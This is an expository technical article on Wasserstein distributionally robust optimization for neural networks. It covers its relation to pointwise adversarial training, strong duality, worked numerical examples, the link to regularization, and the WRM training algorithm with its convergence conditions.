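# Wasserstein distributional robustness: from adversarial training to guarantees for perception systems

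## Average risk, attacked inputs and the distributions in between

Wasserstein distributional robustness measures how well a machine learning model performs when the data it receives in use differ from its training data. The measure is the model's average loss under the least favorable distribution within a set distance of the original one, where distance is the average cost of moving data points from one distribution to the other. It is part of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the study of decisions that have to work for every probability distribution in some set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the field to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how a newsvendor should order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. The use of Wasserstein robustness on neural networks dates from 2017 and grew out of adversarial training,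 which trains models to withstand small malicious changes to their inputs.

### Average risk and pointwise attacks

Let z = (x, y) be a data point, with an input x such as an image and a label y. Let θ be the parameters of a model and ℓ(θ; z) its loss on z, which grows as the prediction gets worse. If data points come from a distribution P₀, the model's average risk is E[ℓ(θ; Z)], the expected loss under P₀. In practice P₀ is unknown, so one takes a sample z₁, …, zₙ from it and looks for the θ with the smallest mean loss (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; zᵢ). This is empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard method of supervised learning.

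ERM is good at finding models that do well on fresh data from P₀. It often fails to find models that withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person may not notice, and that the model nevertheless gets wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore changed the objective. An adversary may first add a perturbation δ to each input, for instance any δ no longer than ε, and training minimizes the loss that remains after the attack:

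E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The maximum is inside the expectation, so the adversary solves a separate problem for every input and can use the full allowance ε each time. This is called a pointwise adversary. Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and pulls the input back into the allowed set after each step. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 46% on CIFAR-10 (small color photographs) against the strongest attacks they tried.

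Average risk concerns a single distribution, P₀, while the attacked version assumes that every input is attacked as strongly as the rules permit. Kuhn and colleagues note that focusing exclusively on the worst case can be overly conservative in practical applications. The distributions in between are those close to P₀ but not equal to it. Deciding which of these count requires a distance between distributions.

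### Transport cost and Wasserstein distance

Picture two distributions P and Q as two piles of sand. A coupling is a plan for reshaping one pile into the other: it lists, for every pair of places, how much sand travels between them. Formally it is a joint distribution of a pair (Z, Z′) in which Z on its own follows P and Z′ on its own follows Q. A transport cost c(z, z′) sets the price of moving one unit of probability from z to z′, and staying put is free. The Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

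W_c(P, Q) = min over couplings of E[c(Z, Z′)]

For classifiers, *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses the squared Euclidean distance between inputs as the transport cost and makes the cost infinite if the label changes. The adversary can then alter a picture of a stop sign but cannot relabel it. A distribution with different class proportions is therefore infinitely far from the original.

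Other authors start from a metric d, set the cost to dᵖ, and take the p-th root of the resulting transport cost to get the Wasserstein distance of order p, written Wₚ. When the cost is squared distance, a budget of ρ in units of cost is a radius of √ρ in units of distance, so it is worth checking whether a published number is a budget or a radius.

A small case can be worked by hand. Let P put probability ½ on the input 0 and ½ on the input 4, let Q put ½ on 1 and ½ on 7, and let all labels agree. Every coupling is fixed by one number t between 0 and ½, the mass that goes from 0 to 1. Then t also goes from 4 to 7, and ½ − t goes along each of the crossed routes, 0 to 7 and 4 to 1. With squared distances the four prices are 1, 9, 49 and 9, so the total is

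t·1 + t·9 + (½ − t)·49 + (½ − t)·9 = 29 − 48t

The optimal plan has t = ½ and a mean squared distance of 5, so W₂ = √5 ≈ 2.24. The mean distance under the same plan is 2, so W₁ = 2. W∞ depends only on the longest move, however little mass travels that far, and here it equals 3. In general, Wₚ never decreases as p grows and tends to W∞, so the set of distributions within a fixed radius shrinks as the order rises.

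### New inputs and new weights

The Wasserstein ball with budget ρ is the set of all distributions P with W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ. Other balls use f-divergences, which compare distributions through the density ratio, which is how many times more likely each point is under P than under P₀. Under two common f-divergences, Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared, a distribution that puts any mass outside the sample is infinitely far from the sample. A ball around n data points therefore contains only distributions that reweight those points.

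In the example above, Q has no input in common with P, so its Kullback–Leibler divergence from P is infinite even though the transport cost is only 5. If the inputs instead stay at 0 and 4 and their weights change from 50:50 to 60:40, the divergence is only 0.02, but the transport cost is 1.6 because a tenth of the mass moves a distance of 4. An f-divergence ball therefore suits changes in how often known cases occur, while a Wasserstein ball suits changes in the cases themselves. Sinha and colleagues choose the Wasserstein ball for this reason, and say that it allows "(in a sense)" robustness to unseen data.

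Reweighting has a further weakness for classifiers, because no choice of weights can produce an error if the model gets every sample point right. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) also cites a 2018 result by Hu and co-authors about smooth stand-ins for the error rate, such as cross-entropy. Under suitable assumptions, and with no limit on the class of models, some classifier that minimizes the worst-case stand-in loss over an f-divergence ball also minimizes the ordinary error on the reference distribution. The extra robustness may therefore add very little.

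Total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, belongs to both families. It is an f-divergence and also a transport distance in which every move has cost 1, whatever its length. A total variation ball can contain distributions with new inputs, but an imperceptible change to an image has the same transport cost as replacing it with a different image.

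### Worst case over distributions, average over inputs

Wasserstein DRO looks for the θ that minimizes

sup of E[ℓ(θ; Z)] over all distributions P of Z with W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ

The central idea here is to take the worst case outside the expectation, whereas Mądry and colleagues took it inside. A bound on this quantity holds for every distribution in the ball, whatever produced it, but it bounds an average, and the ball does not cap how far any single input may move. With a sample of 1,000 images and a squared-distance budget of 0.1, the adversary could use the whole budget to move one image by a distance of 10, because 10²/1,000 = 0.1, and leave the other 999 unchanged.

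Average risk and pointwise adversarial training are both special cases of the Wasserstein objective. If the radius is zero, no mass can move, so the ball contains only P₀ and the objective is the average risk. If the order is infinity and the radius is ε, no mass can move farther than ε, so the adversary's best strategy is to move each input to its own worst point within that distance, as in pointwise adversarial training.

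Linear regression shows the whole range in one formula. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, take the squared loss, keep the labels fixed, and prove that for every order p from 2 to infinity the worst-case loss over a ball of radius δ around the sample equals

max over t of (1/n) Σ (rᵢ + tᵢ‖β‖)², subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 and (1/n) Σ tᵢᵖ ≤ δᵖ

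At order infinity, the constraint becomes tᵢ ≤ δ for every i. β is the vector of coefficients, rᵢ is the absolute error on example i, and tᵢ is the distance by which the adversary moves input i. If distances between inputs are Euclidean, ‖β‖ is the Euclidean length of β. The formula describes adversarial training in which the adversary can move each input by a different distance and only the overall total is fixed.

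For two examples with errors 0 and 2, and with ‖β‖ = 1 and δ = 1, ordinary regression gives an average loss of (0 + 4)/2 = 2. At order infinity each example can move by up to 1, and the worst-case loss is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. At order 2 the adversary does best by using its whole budget on the example with the larger error, moving it by √2, which gives (2 + √2)²/2 ≈ 5.83. Below order 2 the worst case is infinite because the squared loss grows faster than the transport cost, so the order has to suit the loss.

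### Why the distributional adversary is stronger

In *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2017), Staib and Jegelka proved that a distributional adversary does at least as much damage as a pointwise one of equal radius, for any model and any Wasserstein order p, with equality when p is infinite. The proof treats a pointwise attack as a transport plan from the original data distribution to the attacked one. The attack moves each input by at most ε, so the plan's average cost is at most εᵖ and the attacked distribution lies inside the Wasserstein ball of radius ε. The distributional adversary can choose that distribution or a worse one.

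A Wasserstein adversary can usually find a worse distribution than a pointwise adversary can, because it can move some inputs less and others further. Suppose two images lie at distances 0.5 and 1.2 from the nearest input that the model misclassifies, and let the radius be 1. The pointwise adversary can move each image by at most 1, so it can make the model misclassify the first image but not the second, and the error rate is 50%. At order 2, the Wasserstein limit applies to the mean squared movement. Moving both images far enough to be misclassified gives (0.25 + 1.44)/2 = 0.845, which is less than 1, so the Wasserstein adversary can make the model misclassify both.

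If the second image were 1.5 away, flipping both would cost 1.25 and exceed the budget. The adversary could still split that image's probability and move only part of it across the boundary, for an error rate of about 89%. Staib and Jegelka show that for a loss whose rate of change is at most L, an attack that never splits points falls short of one that can by at most LD/n, where D is the largest distance any one point moves. This bound does not cover the error rate, because the error on an image jumps from 0 to 1. Le and colleagues optimize the split explicitly, and at order 2 this lowered accuracy more than the same search for attack points without the optimized split.

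The gap is large on real networks. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023), Bai, Jiang and colleagues attacked leading CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist pointwise attacks.

| Distance between images | Radius | Average accuracy, pointwise attack | Average accuracy, order-2 distributional attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel | 8/255 | 57.66% | 45.46% |
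| Euclidean | 1/2 | 75.78% | 61.69% |

Bai and colleagues saw the predicted drop only when they used a loss that ignores images the model already misclassifies. With standard attack losses, the search used perturbation budget on those images. An attack gives only an upper estimate of a model's true worst-case accuracy, and for distributional attacks a poor search can make that estimate much too high.

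A certificate that bounds the expected loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius ε also bounds the average loss under pointwise attacks of size ε. The converse fails for balls of finite order, so good pointwise accuracy at 8/255 gives no guarantee over the order-2 ball of the same radius.

Training against the stronger, distributional adversary does not always give the best defense against the weaker, pointwise one. In Staib and Jegelka's experiments on MNIST, plain adversarial training did best under an iterated pointwise attack of the kind it was trained on, ERM did worst, as expected, and their distributional methods fell in between. They suggest that their algorithm may not have reached the optimum, or that the model may have given up some pointwise robustness to counter the stronger adversary. The experiments did confirm the link between the two adversaries. As the Wasserstein order rose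 from 2 to 7, the distances by which the distributional adversary moved individual images concentrated around 0.1, the value that pointwise training imposes on every image.

The Wasserstein ball also has a statistical justification. If the true distribution lies within ε₁ of the sample, a bound at radius ε₁ + ε₂ around the sample covers pointwise attacks of size ε₂ on the true distribution, including inputs nobody has collected. However, the general bound on ε₁ that Bai and colleagues use shrinks only like N^(−1/d) for N samples in d dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so halving that bound would take 2³⁰⁷² times as much data. A usable certificate for images therefore has to control sampling error in some other way.

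### From the idea to a certificate

Two groups brought Wasserstein DRO to neural networks at almost the same time. Staib and Jegelka presented their comparison at a NIPS workshop in 2017. Sinha and colleagues released their paper that October and published it at ICLR in 2018. Staib and Jegelka kept the budget fixed and let the adversary divide it among the examples. Sinha and colleagues replaced the budget with a penalty γ on transport. Strong duality justifies this change, which lets the adversary treat each example separately again, but no simple formula gives the γ that matches a desired radius. The penalized form has nonetheless become common in practice, according to *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), which applies DRO to CIFAR-10 and to control tasks with uncertain physical parameters.

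Someone who needs a guarantee for a perception system, such as a network that estimates a vehicle's position from camera images, would go through the following steps:

1. Turn the ball into a penalized attack on each example.
2. Train the network on the attacked examples.
3. Compute the certificate, an upper bound on the average loss under every distribution in the ball.
4. Test the bound against actual attacks and convert the loss into an error rate.
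5. Write that rate into a perception contract, which maps each true state to the set of perception outputs that keep the control system safe.
6. Carry the contract through the control loop to get a statement about the behavior of the whole system.
7. Judge whether the shifts expected in use, such as weather or a new camera, fall inside the certified ball, and revise the cost or the budget if they do not.

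## Turning the ball into a penalized attack on each example

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, so a computer cannot search it directly. Strong duality replaces the search with two easier problems. The first is to attack each example separately, with a penalty for moving it. The second is to minimize over a single number, the weight of that penalty.

### The duality formula

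Fix the model and write ℓ(z) for its loss on the data point z. Let L(ρ) be the worst-case average loss over the ball with budget ρ around P₀. For a penalty γ ≥ 0, the robust surrogate of a data point z₀ is

φ_γ(z₀) = sup over z of [ℓ(z) − γ c(z, z₀)]

This is the most an adversary can get out of z₀ if each unit of transport cost takes γ off the payoff. It is never less than ℓ(z₀), because staying put is free. Strong duality is the following equation for ρ > 0, in which Z₀ follows P₀:

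L(ρ) = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E[φ_γ(Z₀)] }

The only distribution left on the right-hand side is P₀. If P₀ is the empirical distribution of n points, the expectation is the mean of n surrogates.

Several groups proved versions of this formula within a few years. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) takes P₀ to be a finite sample, uses a norm as the cost, and requires the loss to be a maximum of finitely many concave functions. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) allows any reference distribution on a complete separable metric space. It requires the loss to have a finite average under P₀ and to be upper semicontinuous (wherever it jumps, it takes the higher value), and the cost to be lower semicontinuous (it takes the lower value). *Distributionally Robust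 Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) covers costs dᵖ for every p ≥ 1.

Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) prove the most general version in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Their cost can be any measurable function that is zero when a point does not move. It may be infinite, which covers the usual rule that the adversary cannot change labels. The main remaining condition is interchangeability, which means that picking the best z for each z₀ and then averaging must give the same value as picking the best joint plan. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient, and that it always holds if P₀ is a finite sample. The formula therefore holds at every positive budget for a network evaluated on a test set.

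### Every penalty gives a valid bound

Blanchet and Murthy give a short proof of one half of the formula, that the right-hand side is at least L(ρ). Let γ ≥ 0, let P be any distribution in the ball, and let (Z, Z₀) be a coupling of P and P₀ whose average cost is at most ρ.

1. ℓ(Z) − γ c(Z, Z₀) ≤ φ_γ(Z₀), because the surrogate is the largest value that the left-hand side can take.
2. ℓ(Z) ≤ φ_γ(Z₀) + γ c(Z, Z₀), after adding the transport charge to both sides.
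3. E[ℓ(Z)] ≤ E[φ_γ(Z₀)] + γ E[c(Z, Z₀)], after averaging over the coupling.
4. E[ℓ(Z)] ≤ E[φ_γ(Z₀)] + γρ, because the average cost is at most ρ.

Line 4 holds for every P in the ball, including the worst one, and for every γ, including the one that minimizes the right-hand side.

A certificate needs only this half, because a badly chosen γ gives a bound that is higher than necessary but still valid. But the proof requires the true supremum in the surrogate, so an attack that stops short of the maximum can produce a number that is too low.

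### Why the best penalty gives equality

For the other half, Zhang and colleagues start from the fact that L(ρ) is concave, meaning that each further unit of budget adds no more to the worst-case loss than the one before. To see why, suppose that one attack plan reaches an average loss of L(ρ₁) with budget ρ₁ and another reaches L(ρ₂) with budget ρ₂. An adversary who tosses a fair coin for each data point to choose between the plans uses an average budget of (ρ₁ + ρ₂)/2 and causes an average loss of (L(ρ₁) + L(ρ₂))/2. The worst-case loss at that budget is at least this high, so L is concave.

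Because the curve L(ρ) is concave, at every positive budget there is a straight line that touches it and never falls below it. The lowest line of slope γ that stays on or above the curve has height at ρ = 0 equal to the largest value of L(ρ) − γρ over all budgets ρ. This is the most an adversary with no budget limit can achieve after subtracting a penalty of γ per unit of transport. Without a shared limit, the adversary can attack each data point separately, so this height equals E[φ_γ(Z₀)]. At budget ρ the line therefore has height γρ + E[φ_γ(Z₀)], and minimizing over γ gives the line that touches the curve at ρ. The optimal γ is the slope of the curve there, which is the extra loss per additional unit of budget.

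The formula can fail at ρ = 0, because a concave curve may jump at its left end. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, all the data lie at x = 0, the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else, and the transport cost is the distance moved. L(0) is 0, but with any positive budget the adversary can shift all the data slightly and raise the loss to 1. The formula's right-hand side equals 1 even at ρ = 0.

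Both sides of the formula can also be infinite, for example when the loss is squared and the order is below 2. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with all the data at 0, loss x² and order 1. An adversary with radius δ can move a fraction δ/R of the mass to distance R. The average distance moved is always δ, but the average loss is δR, which grows without limit as R increases. The dual is infinite too, because x² − γ|x| has no upper limit for any γ.

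The proof by Gao and Kleywegt is constructive and gives the worst-case distribution when one exists. Each sample point moves to a maximizer of its own penalized loss at the optimal γ, except that one point may have to split its mass between two maximizers to use up the budget exactly. In the earlier example with a radius of 1 and two images at distances 0.5 and 1.5 from the nearest misclassified input, the adversary split the second image's mass. The optimal γ there is 1/1.5² ≈ 0.44, the penalty at which the adversary does equally well by moving the second image or leaving it alone.

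### A linear loss worked in full

Let the input x be a single number, let the loss be ℓ(x) = ax + b, and let the cost be the squared distance. If the adversary moves x₀ by t, the penalized loss is

ℓ(x₀) + at − γt²

The derivative in t is a − 2γt, so the best move is t = a/(2γ) and the surrogate is

φ_γ(x₀) = ℓ(x₀) + a²/(4γ)

The added term is the same for every data point, so the dual bound is E[ℓ] + γρ + a²/(4γ). Its derivative in γ is ρ − a²/(4γ²), which is zero at γ = |a|/(2√ρ). At that value the last two terms both equal |a|√ρ/2, and therefore

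L(ρ) = E[ℓ] + |a|√ρ

With a = 2 and ρ = 0.01, the optimal γ is 10 and the increase is 0.2. The adversary attains this increase by moving every point by 2/20 = 0.1, which raises the loss by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The squared distance is 0.1² = 0.01 per point, which uses exactly the whole budget. Half the optimal γ gives a valid but loose bound on the increase of 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, and twice the optimal γ gives the same bound, as 0.2 + 0.05.

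### Fixing the budget or fixing the penalty

The constrained problem fixes ρ and minimizes the worst-case loss over models θ. By duality, this means minimizing γρ + E[φ_γ(θ; Z₀)] over θ and γ together. The Lagrangian problem fixes γ and minimizes E[φ_γ(θ; Z₀)] over θ alone.

Sinha and colleagues chose the Lagrangian problem because they consider the constrained version intractable for deep networks at an arbitrary ρ. If the loss is smooth in the input and γ is large enough, the penalized loss is concave and gradient ascent finds its maximum. A prescribed budget may require a γ too small for this to hold.

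Once γ is fixed, one can no longer choose the budget. It has to be measured after training, as the average transport cost of the penalized attack (the achieved robustness). In the linear example this is a²/(4γ²). At γ = 10, a model with slope 2 has an achieved robustness of 0.01 and a model with slope 4 has one of 0.04, so training two models with the same γ does not make them comparable at the same budget. The γ that matches a given budget also depends on the scale of the loss and the pixels. Doubling the loss doubles this γ. Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 divides it by 65,025, because squared distances grow by that factor.

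The two problems can even select different models. Suppose the choice is between two linear losses:

| Model | Average loss | Slope | Penalized objective at γ = 10 | Worst-case loss at ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.75 | 4 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

A has the lower penalized objective, although B has the lower worst-case loss at a budget of 0.01. This happens because the penalized objective grows with the square of the slope, while the worst-case loss grows only linearly with it.

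Every solution of the constrained problem minimizes the penalized objective at its own optimal γ. For B at ρ = 0.01, that γ is 20, where the penalized objective is 0.95 for B and 1.05 for A. But the optimal γ depends on the solution, so it isn't known before training. Meeting a target budget usually takes several runs with different values of γ, or a rule that adjusts γ during training.

### Small radii and the input gradient

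For most losses the surrogate has no closed form. If the radius is small, however, the loss is nearly linear around each data point, and something close to the linear example applies. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, made this precise. Let δ be the radius in Wasserstein distance of order p, with 1 < p < ∞, and define q by 1/p + 1/q = 1. If the loss has a continuous gradient in the input that grows no faster than the input's length to the power p − 1, then for a fixed model

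worst-case loss = average loss + δ · (E[‖∇ₓℓ‖^q])^(1/q) + o(δ)

where o(δ) stands for an error that shrinks faster than δ.

The formula follows from treating the adversary's moves as random perturbations of bounded average size. Moving an input a distance t in the direction of steepest increase raises the loss by about t‖∇ₓℓ‖. The adversary chooses the distances to maximize the average increase while keeping the average of tᵖ at or below δᵖ. Hölder's inequality gives a maximum of δ times the q-norm of the gradient lengths, reached when t is proportional to ‖∇ₓℓ‖^(q−1).

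The order p thus decides how to average the gradient lengths over the data. Take two inputs with gradient lengths 1 and 3 and a radius of 0.1:

| Order p | q | Norm of the gradient lengths | Increase in loss | Distances moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | mean: 2 | 0.200 | 0.100 and 0.100 |
| 2 | 2 | root mean square: 2.24 | 0.224 | 0.045 and 0.134 |
| 1.5 | 3 | cube root of the mean cube: 2.41 | 0.241 | 0.017 and 0.155 |

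As the order falls, the adversary concentrates on the inputs where the loss is steepest.

Bai and colleagues extended the expansion to neural networks with a Lipschitz loss, whose rate of change is bounded, and included order infinity. They used the optimal moves to build the distributional attack behind their CIFAR-10 results. The distance between images determines how to measure the loss gradient at a single input. If that distance is the largest change to any pixel, the gradient's length is the sum of the absolute values of its components, and the steepest direction changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient component. At order infinity this is the fast gradient sign method, a standard one-step attack. Repeating the step with a projection gives the projected gradient descent that Mądry and colleagues used.

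With squared distance as the cost, the radius is √ρ, so the increase is roughly G√ρ, where G is the root mean square gradient length. Its derivative in ρ gives a first guess for the penalty, γ ≈ G/(2√ρ).

Bartl and colleagues also found that, at small radii, retraining gives no first-order improvement over a well-chosen model among those that already minimize the average loss. The choice may still matter for a large network, which can have many such models with different gradient norms.

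The expansion is an approximation that can underestimate the worst case, so it cannot serve as a certificate. In the regression example with errors 0 and 2 and ‖β‖ = 1, the average loss is 2, and the gradient lengths are 0 and 4, with a root mean square of 2.83. At a radius of 0.1, the first-order value is 2.283 and the exact order-2 worst case is 2.293. At a radius of 1, the values are 4.83 and 5.83, so the approximation is too low by 1.

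In *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, Sauldubois (2026) derived the next term exactly, where earlier work had only an upper bound. For order 2 and a one-dimensional input, it is δ²/2 times a weighted average of the loss's second derivative, with weights proportional to the squared gradient. In the regression example the second derivative is 2, so the term is δ² and accounts for the whole gap. The theorem does not cover that example or most uses in machine learning. It assumes that no single data point has positive probability, which rules out finite samples, and that the gradient stays away from zero, which is doubtful for a network that fits many examples almost perfectly. It also requires a curvature condition that holds if the loss is strongly concave in the input.

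### Where robustness is exactly regularization

Regularization adds a penalty on the size of a model's coefficients to its average loss, in order to limit overfitting. For some models, the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball exactly equals a regularized loss of this kind at every radius. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, trace the connection between robustness and regularization to work by El Ghaoui and Lebret on least squares. They show that classical regularized models are special cases of Wasserstein DRO in which moving a label has infinite transport cost. The transport cost for inputs then determines the form of the penalty, and the radius determines its weight.

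Linear regression with absolute errors and order 1 is the simplest case. Moving an input by a distance t raises its error by at most t‖β‖ and costs the adversary γt. If γ is smaller than ‖β‖, the adversary gains without limit and the surrogate is infinite. If γ is at least ‖β‖, moving never pays, so the surrogate is just the original error rᵢ. The best γ is therefore ‖β‖, and the worst-case loss at radius δ is

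(1/n) Σ rᵢ + δ‖β‖

If the distance between inputs is the largest change in any coordinate, ‖β‖ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. This sum is the penalty in the Lasso, a method that sets many coefficients to zero.

For squared errors and order 2, the surrogate is γrᵢ²/(γ − ‖β‖²) as long as γ is larger than ‖β‖². Minimizing the dual bound over γ gives

(√M + δ‖β‖)²

where M is the mean squared error. For errors 0 and 2, ‖β‖ = 1 and δ = 1, this is (√2 + 1)² ≈ 5.83, the same value as in the earlier calculation. A model that minimizes this expression also minimizes √M + δ‖β‖. With the largest coordinate change as the distance, that is the objective of the square-root Lasso, a variant whose penalty weight can be set without knowing how noisy the data are.

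Blanchet and co-authors established the order-2 case in 2019. Stefansson and colleagues, whose September 2026 formula covers all orders from 2 to infinity, prove that the whole family shares the square-root Lasso's insensitivity to the noise level. With a suitable radius, the error of the fitted values shrinks like 1/√n for n examples, or like 1/n under further conditions on the inputs and the number of nonzero coefficients. They also show that, if there are more coefficients than examples, a small enough radius gives the smallest coefficients that fit the data perfectly, while a large enough radius sets every coefficient to zero.

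These exact results depend on how simply a linear model responds to its input. For neural networks, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues offer a regularized problem that only approximates the robust one.

### Robustness to most perturbations of each input

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) offers another compromise between average risk and the worst attack on every input. It keeps a fixed set of allowed perturbations around each input, such as all those no longer than ε, but lets the model fail on a small share τ of them. (The paper calls this share ρ, which is unrelated to the transport budget.) Measuring this share requires choosing a probability distribution over the perturbations, such as the uniform one. The loss at an input is the smallest number u that the perturbed loss exceeds with probability at most τ, and training minimizes the average of u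 over the data. At τ = 0 the method is pointwise adversarial training, except that it ignores sets of perturbations that have probability zero.

The motivation for probabilistic robustness is that a few rare perturbations may cause most of the accuracy loss from adversarial training. In the high-dimensional settings that Robey and colleagues analyze, probabilistically robust classifiers, unlike adversarially robust ones, match the ordinary accuracy of the best possible classifier. On CIFAR-10, their method beat all the baselines by six percentage points in tests of robustness to 99% of the perturbations within a limit on the largest pixel change.

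The requirement becomes much weaker in high dimensions, as a linear loss illustrates. Suppose the gradient has length 2 and perturbations are uniform in a Euclidean ball of radius 0.1. The worst perturbation raises the loss by 0.2. But in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a random perturbation is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so 99% of perturbations raise the loss by less than about 0.0084.

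An attacker can choose perturbations only from the remaining 1%. The resulting distribution still lies inside the Wasserstein ball of radius ε, so a Wasserstein certificate bounds the average loss on it, but probabilistic robustness does not. The certificate also covers some distributions in which inputs move farther than ε.

Probabilistic robustness can describe a single image, for example by stating that at least 99% of the allowed perturbations leave its classification correct. That share can be estimated by sampling perturbations, without solving a maximization problem. A Wasserstein certificate implies only a weaker version of this. Random perturbations no longer than ε produce a distribution inside the ball, so a certified error rate of at most 0.2% also holds under them. At most 20% of inputs can therefore fail on more than 1% of their perturbations, but the certificate does not identify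 those inputs.

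## Training with the penalized objective

Once γ is fixed, each training example has its own attack problem. Training alternates between solving that problem and updating the model at the attacked point. Sinha and colleagues call their version WRM, for Wasserstein risk minimization.

### The WRM algorithm

Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a data point z₀ from the training set.
2. Starting at z₀, climb the penalized loss ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z₀) by gradient ascent in z. Call the end point ẑ.
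3. Replace θ with θ − α∇ℓ(θ; ẑ), where α is the step size and the gradient is taken in θ.

Step 3 treats ẑ as a constant, although the best attack depends on the model. This is correct if ẑ is the exact maximizer. A small change in θ shifts the maximizer, but the penalized loss is flat there, so the shift has no first-order effect on the loss.

Projected gradient descent, the attack Mądry and colleagues used, differs only in step 2, where it uses a fixed limit on distance instead of a penalty. With squared distance as the transport cost, WRM's penalty pulls each point back with a force of 2γ times the distance it has moved, so points move farther where the loss is steep.

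### Why a large penalty makes the attack solvable

Gradient ascent is sure to find the best attack if the penalized loss has a single peak. To guarantee this, Sinha and colleagues assume that the gradient of the loss in z changes by at most L per unit of distance. L is the smoothness constant of the loss, and for any two points z and z′

ℓ(z′) ≤ ℓ(z) + ⟨∇ℓ(z), z′ − z⟩ + (L/2)‖z′ − z‖²

They also assume that the cost curves upward at least as fast as half the squared distance:

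c(z′, z₀) ≥ c(z, z₀) + ⟨∇c(z, z₀), z′ − z⟩ + ½‖z′ − z‖²

Write f for the penalized loss ℓ − γc. Subtracting γ times the second line from the first gives

f(z′) ≤ f(z) + ⟨∇f(z), z′ − z⟩ − ((γ − L)/2)‖z′ − z‖²

If γ is larger than L, f is strongly concave, meaning that its graph drops below each of its tangent planes at least quadratically. f then has one peak, and gradient ascent converges to it at a geometric rate. The full squared distance has twice the curvature that the second line requires, so the condition for that cost is γ > L/2, which is how *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* states it.

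For example, suppose a classifier has a single input x and the loss log(1 + e^(−4x)) on positive examples. The slope of this loss never exceeds 4 in size, and its second derivative reaches its maximum of 4 at the decision boundary, x = 0. So L = 4, and with squared distance γ must exceed 2. At the best attack, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, which is 2γ times the distance moved, so no point can move farther than 4/(2γ), which is less than 1.

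In general, a γ above the threshold keeps every move shorter than G/L, where G is the largest gradient length. The concavity condition therefore limits how much robustness we can train for with a guarantee, and the limit is lower for a loss that curves more sharply.

### What an inexact attack does to training

If the loss is convex in θ and the penalized loss is concave in z, stochastic gradient methods approach the minimum of the penalized objective at a rate of 1/√T over T steps. Neural network losses are not convex in θ, and for them Sinha and colleagues prove convergence to a stationary point, which need not be a minimum. Write F(θ) for the average surrogate, and m for the strength of the concavity, which is γ − L in the bound above and 2γ − L for squared distance. If every attack comes within ε of the true maximum, then with a suitable constant step size

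average of E‖∇F(θ)‖² over T steps ≤ σ√(8KΔ/T) + (2B²/m)ε

σ² bounds the variance of the stochastic gradients, Δ is the initial value of F minus its minimum, and K is the smoothness constant of F. B measures how fast the gradient of the loss with respect to θ changes with the input.

Quadrupling the number of training steps halves the first term but leaves the second unchanged, because an attack that stops slightly below the maximum also stops slightly away from the input that attains it, and the model's gradient is then computed at the wrong input. Both terms grow as γ approaches the threshold, because K also contains a multiple of 1/m.

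Later analyses do not require concavity in the input, but their bounds still include an error term for the attack. For losses convex in θ, *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* bounds the distance from the optimum by a term that shrinks like 1/√T plus the average amount by which the attacks fall short of the maximum. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adjusts the penalty during the search for the worst case. Its theorem assumes an exact maximizer at each penalty update. Using approximate maximizers adds their average error to the bound.

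The closer γ is to the threshold, the more ascent steps are needed. With squared distance and γ = L, each step of the standard fixed size removes at least a third of the remaining gap to the peak, so 15 steps leave at most 0.23% of it. With γ = 0.55L, each step is guaranteed to remove only 1/21 of the remaining gap, so 15 steps may leave as much as 48%. Sinha and colleagues used 15 steps throughout. Their implementation took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other kinds of adversarial training.

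### ReLU networks and the concavity check

Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so the loss gradient can change abruptly between neighboring inputs. Such a loss has no finite L, so no γ meets the condition. The exponential linear unit (ELU) equals its input x when x is positive and eˣ − 1 when x is negative, which makes its slope continuous. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend ELUs or sigmoids.

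They also show that finding the worst perturbation for a ReLU network is NP-hard. The proof uses work by Katz and co-authors, who encoded 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true, in the weights of a network. The formula can be true exactly when some allowed perturbation raises the loss to a certain level. An algorithm that always found the worst perturbation would therefore solve 3-SAT.

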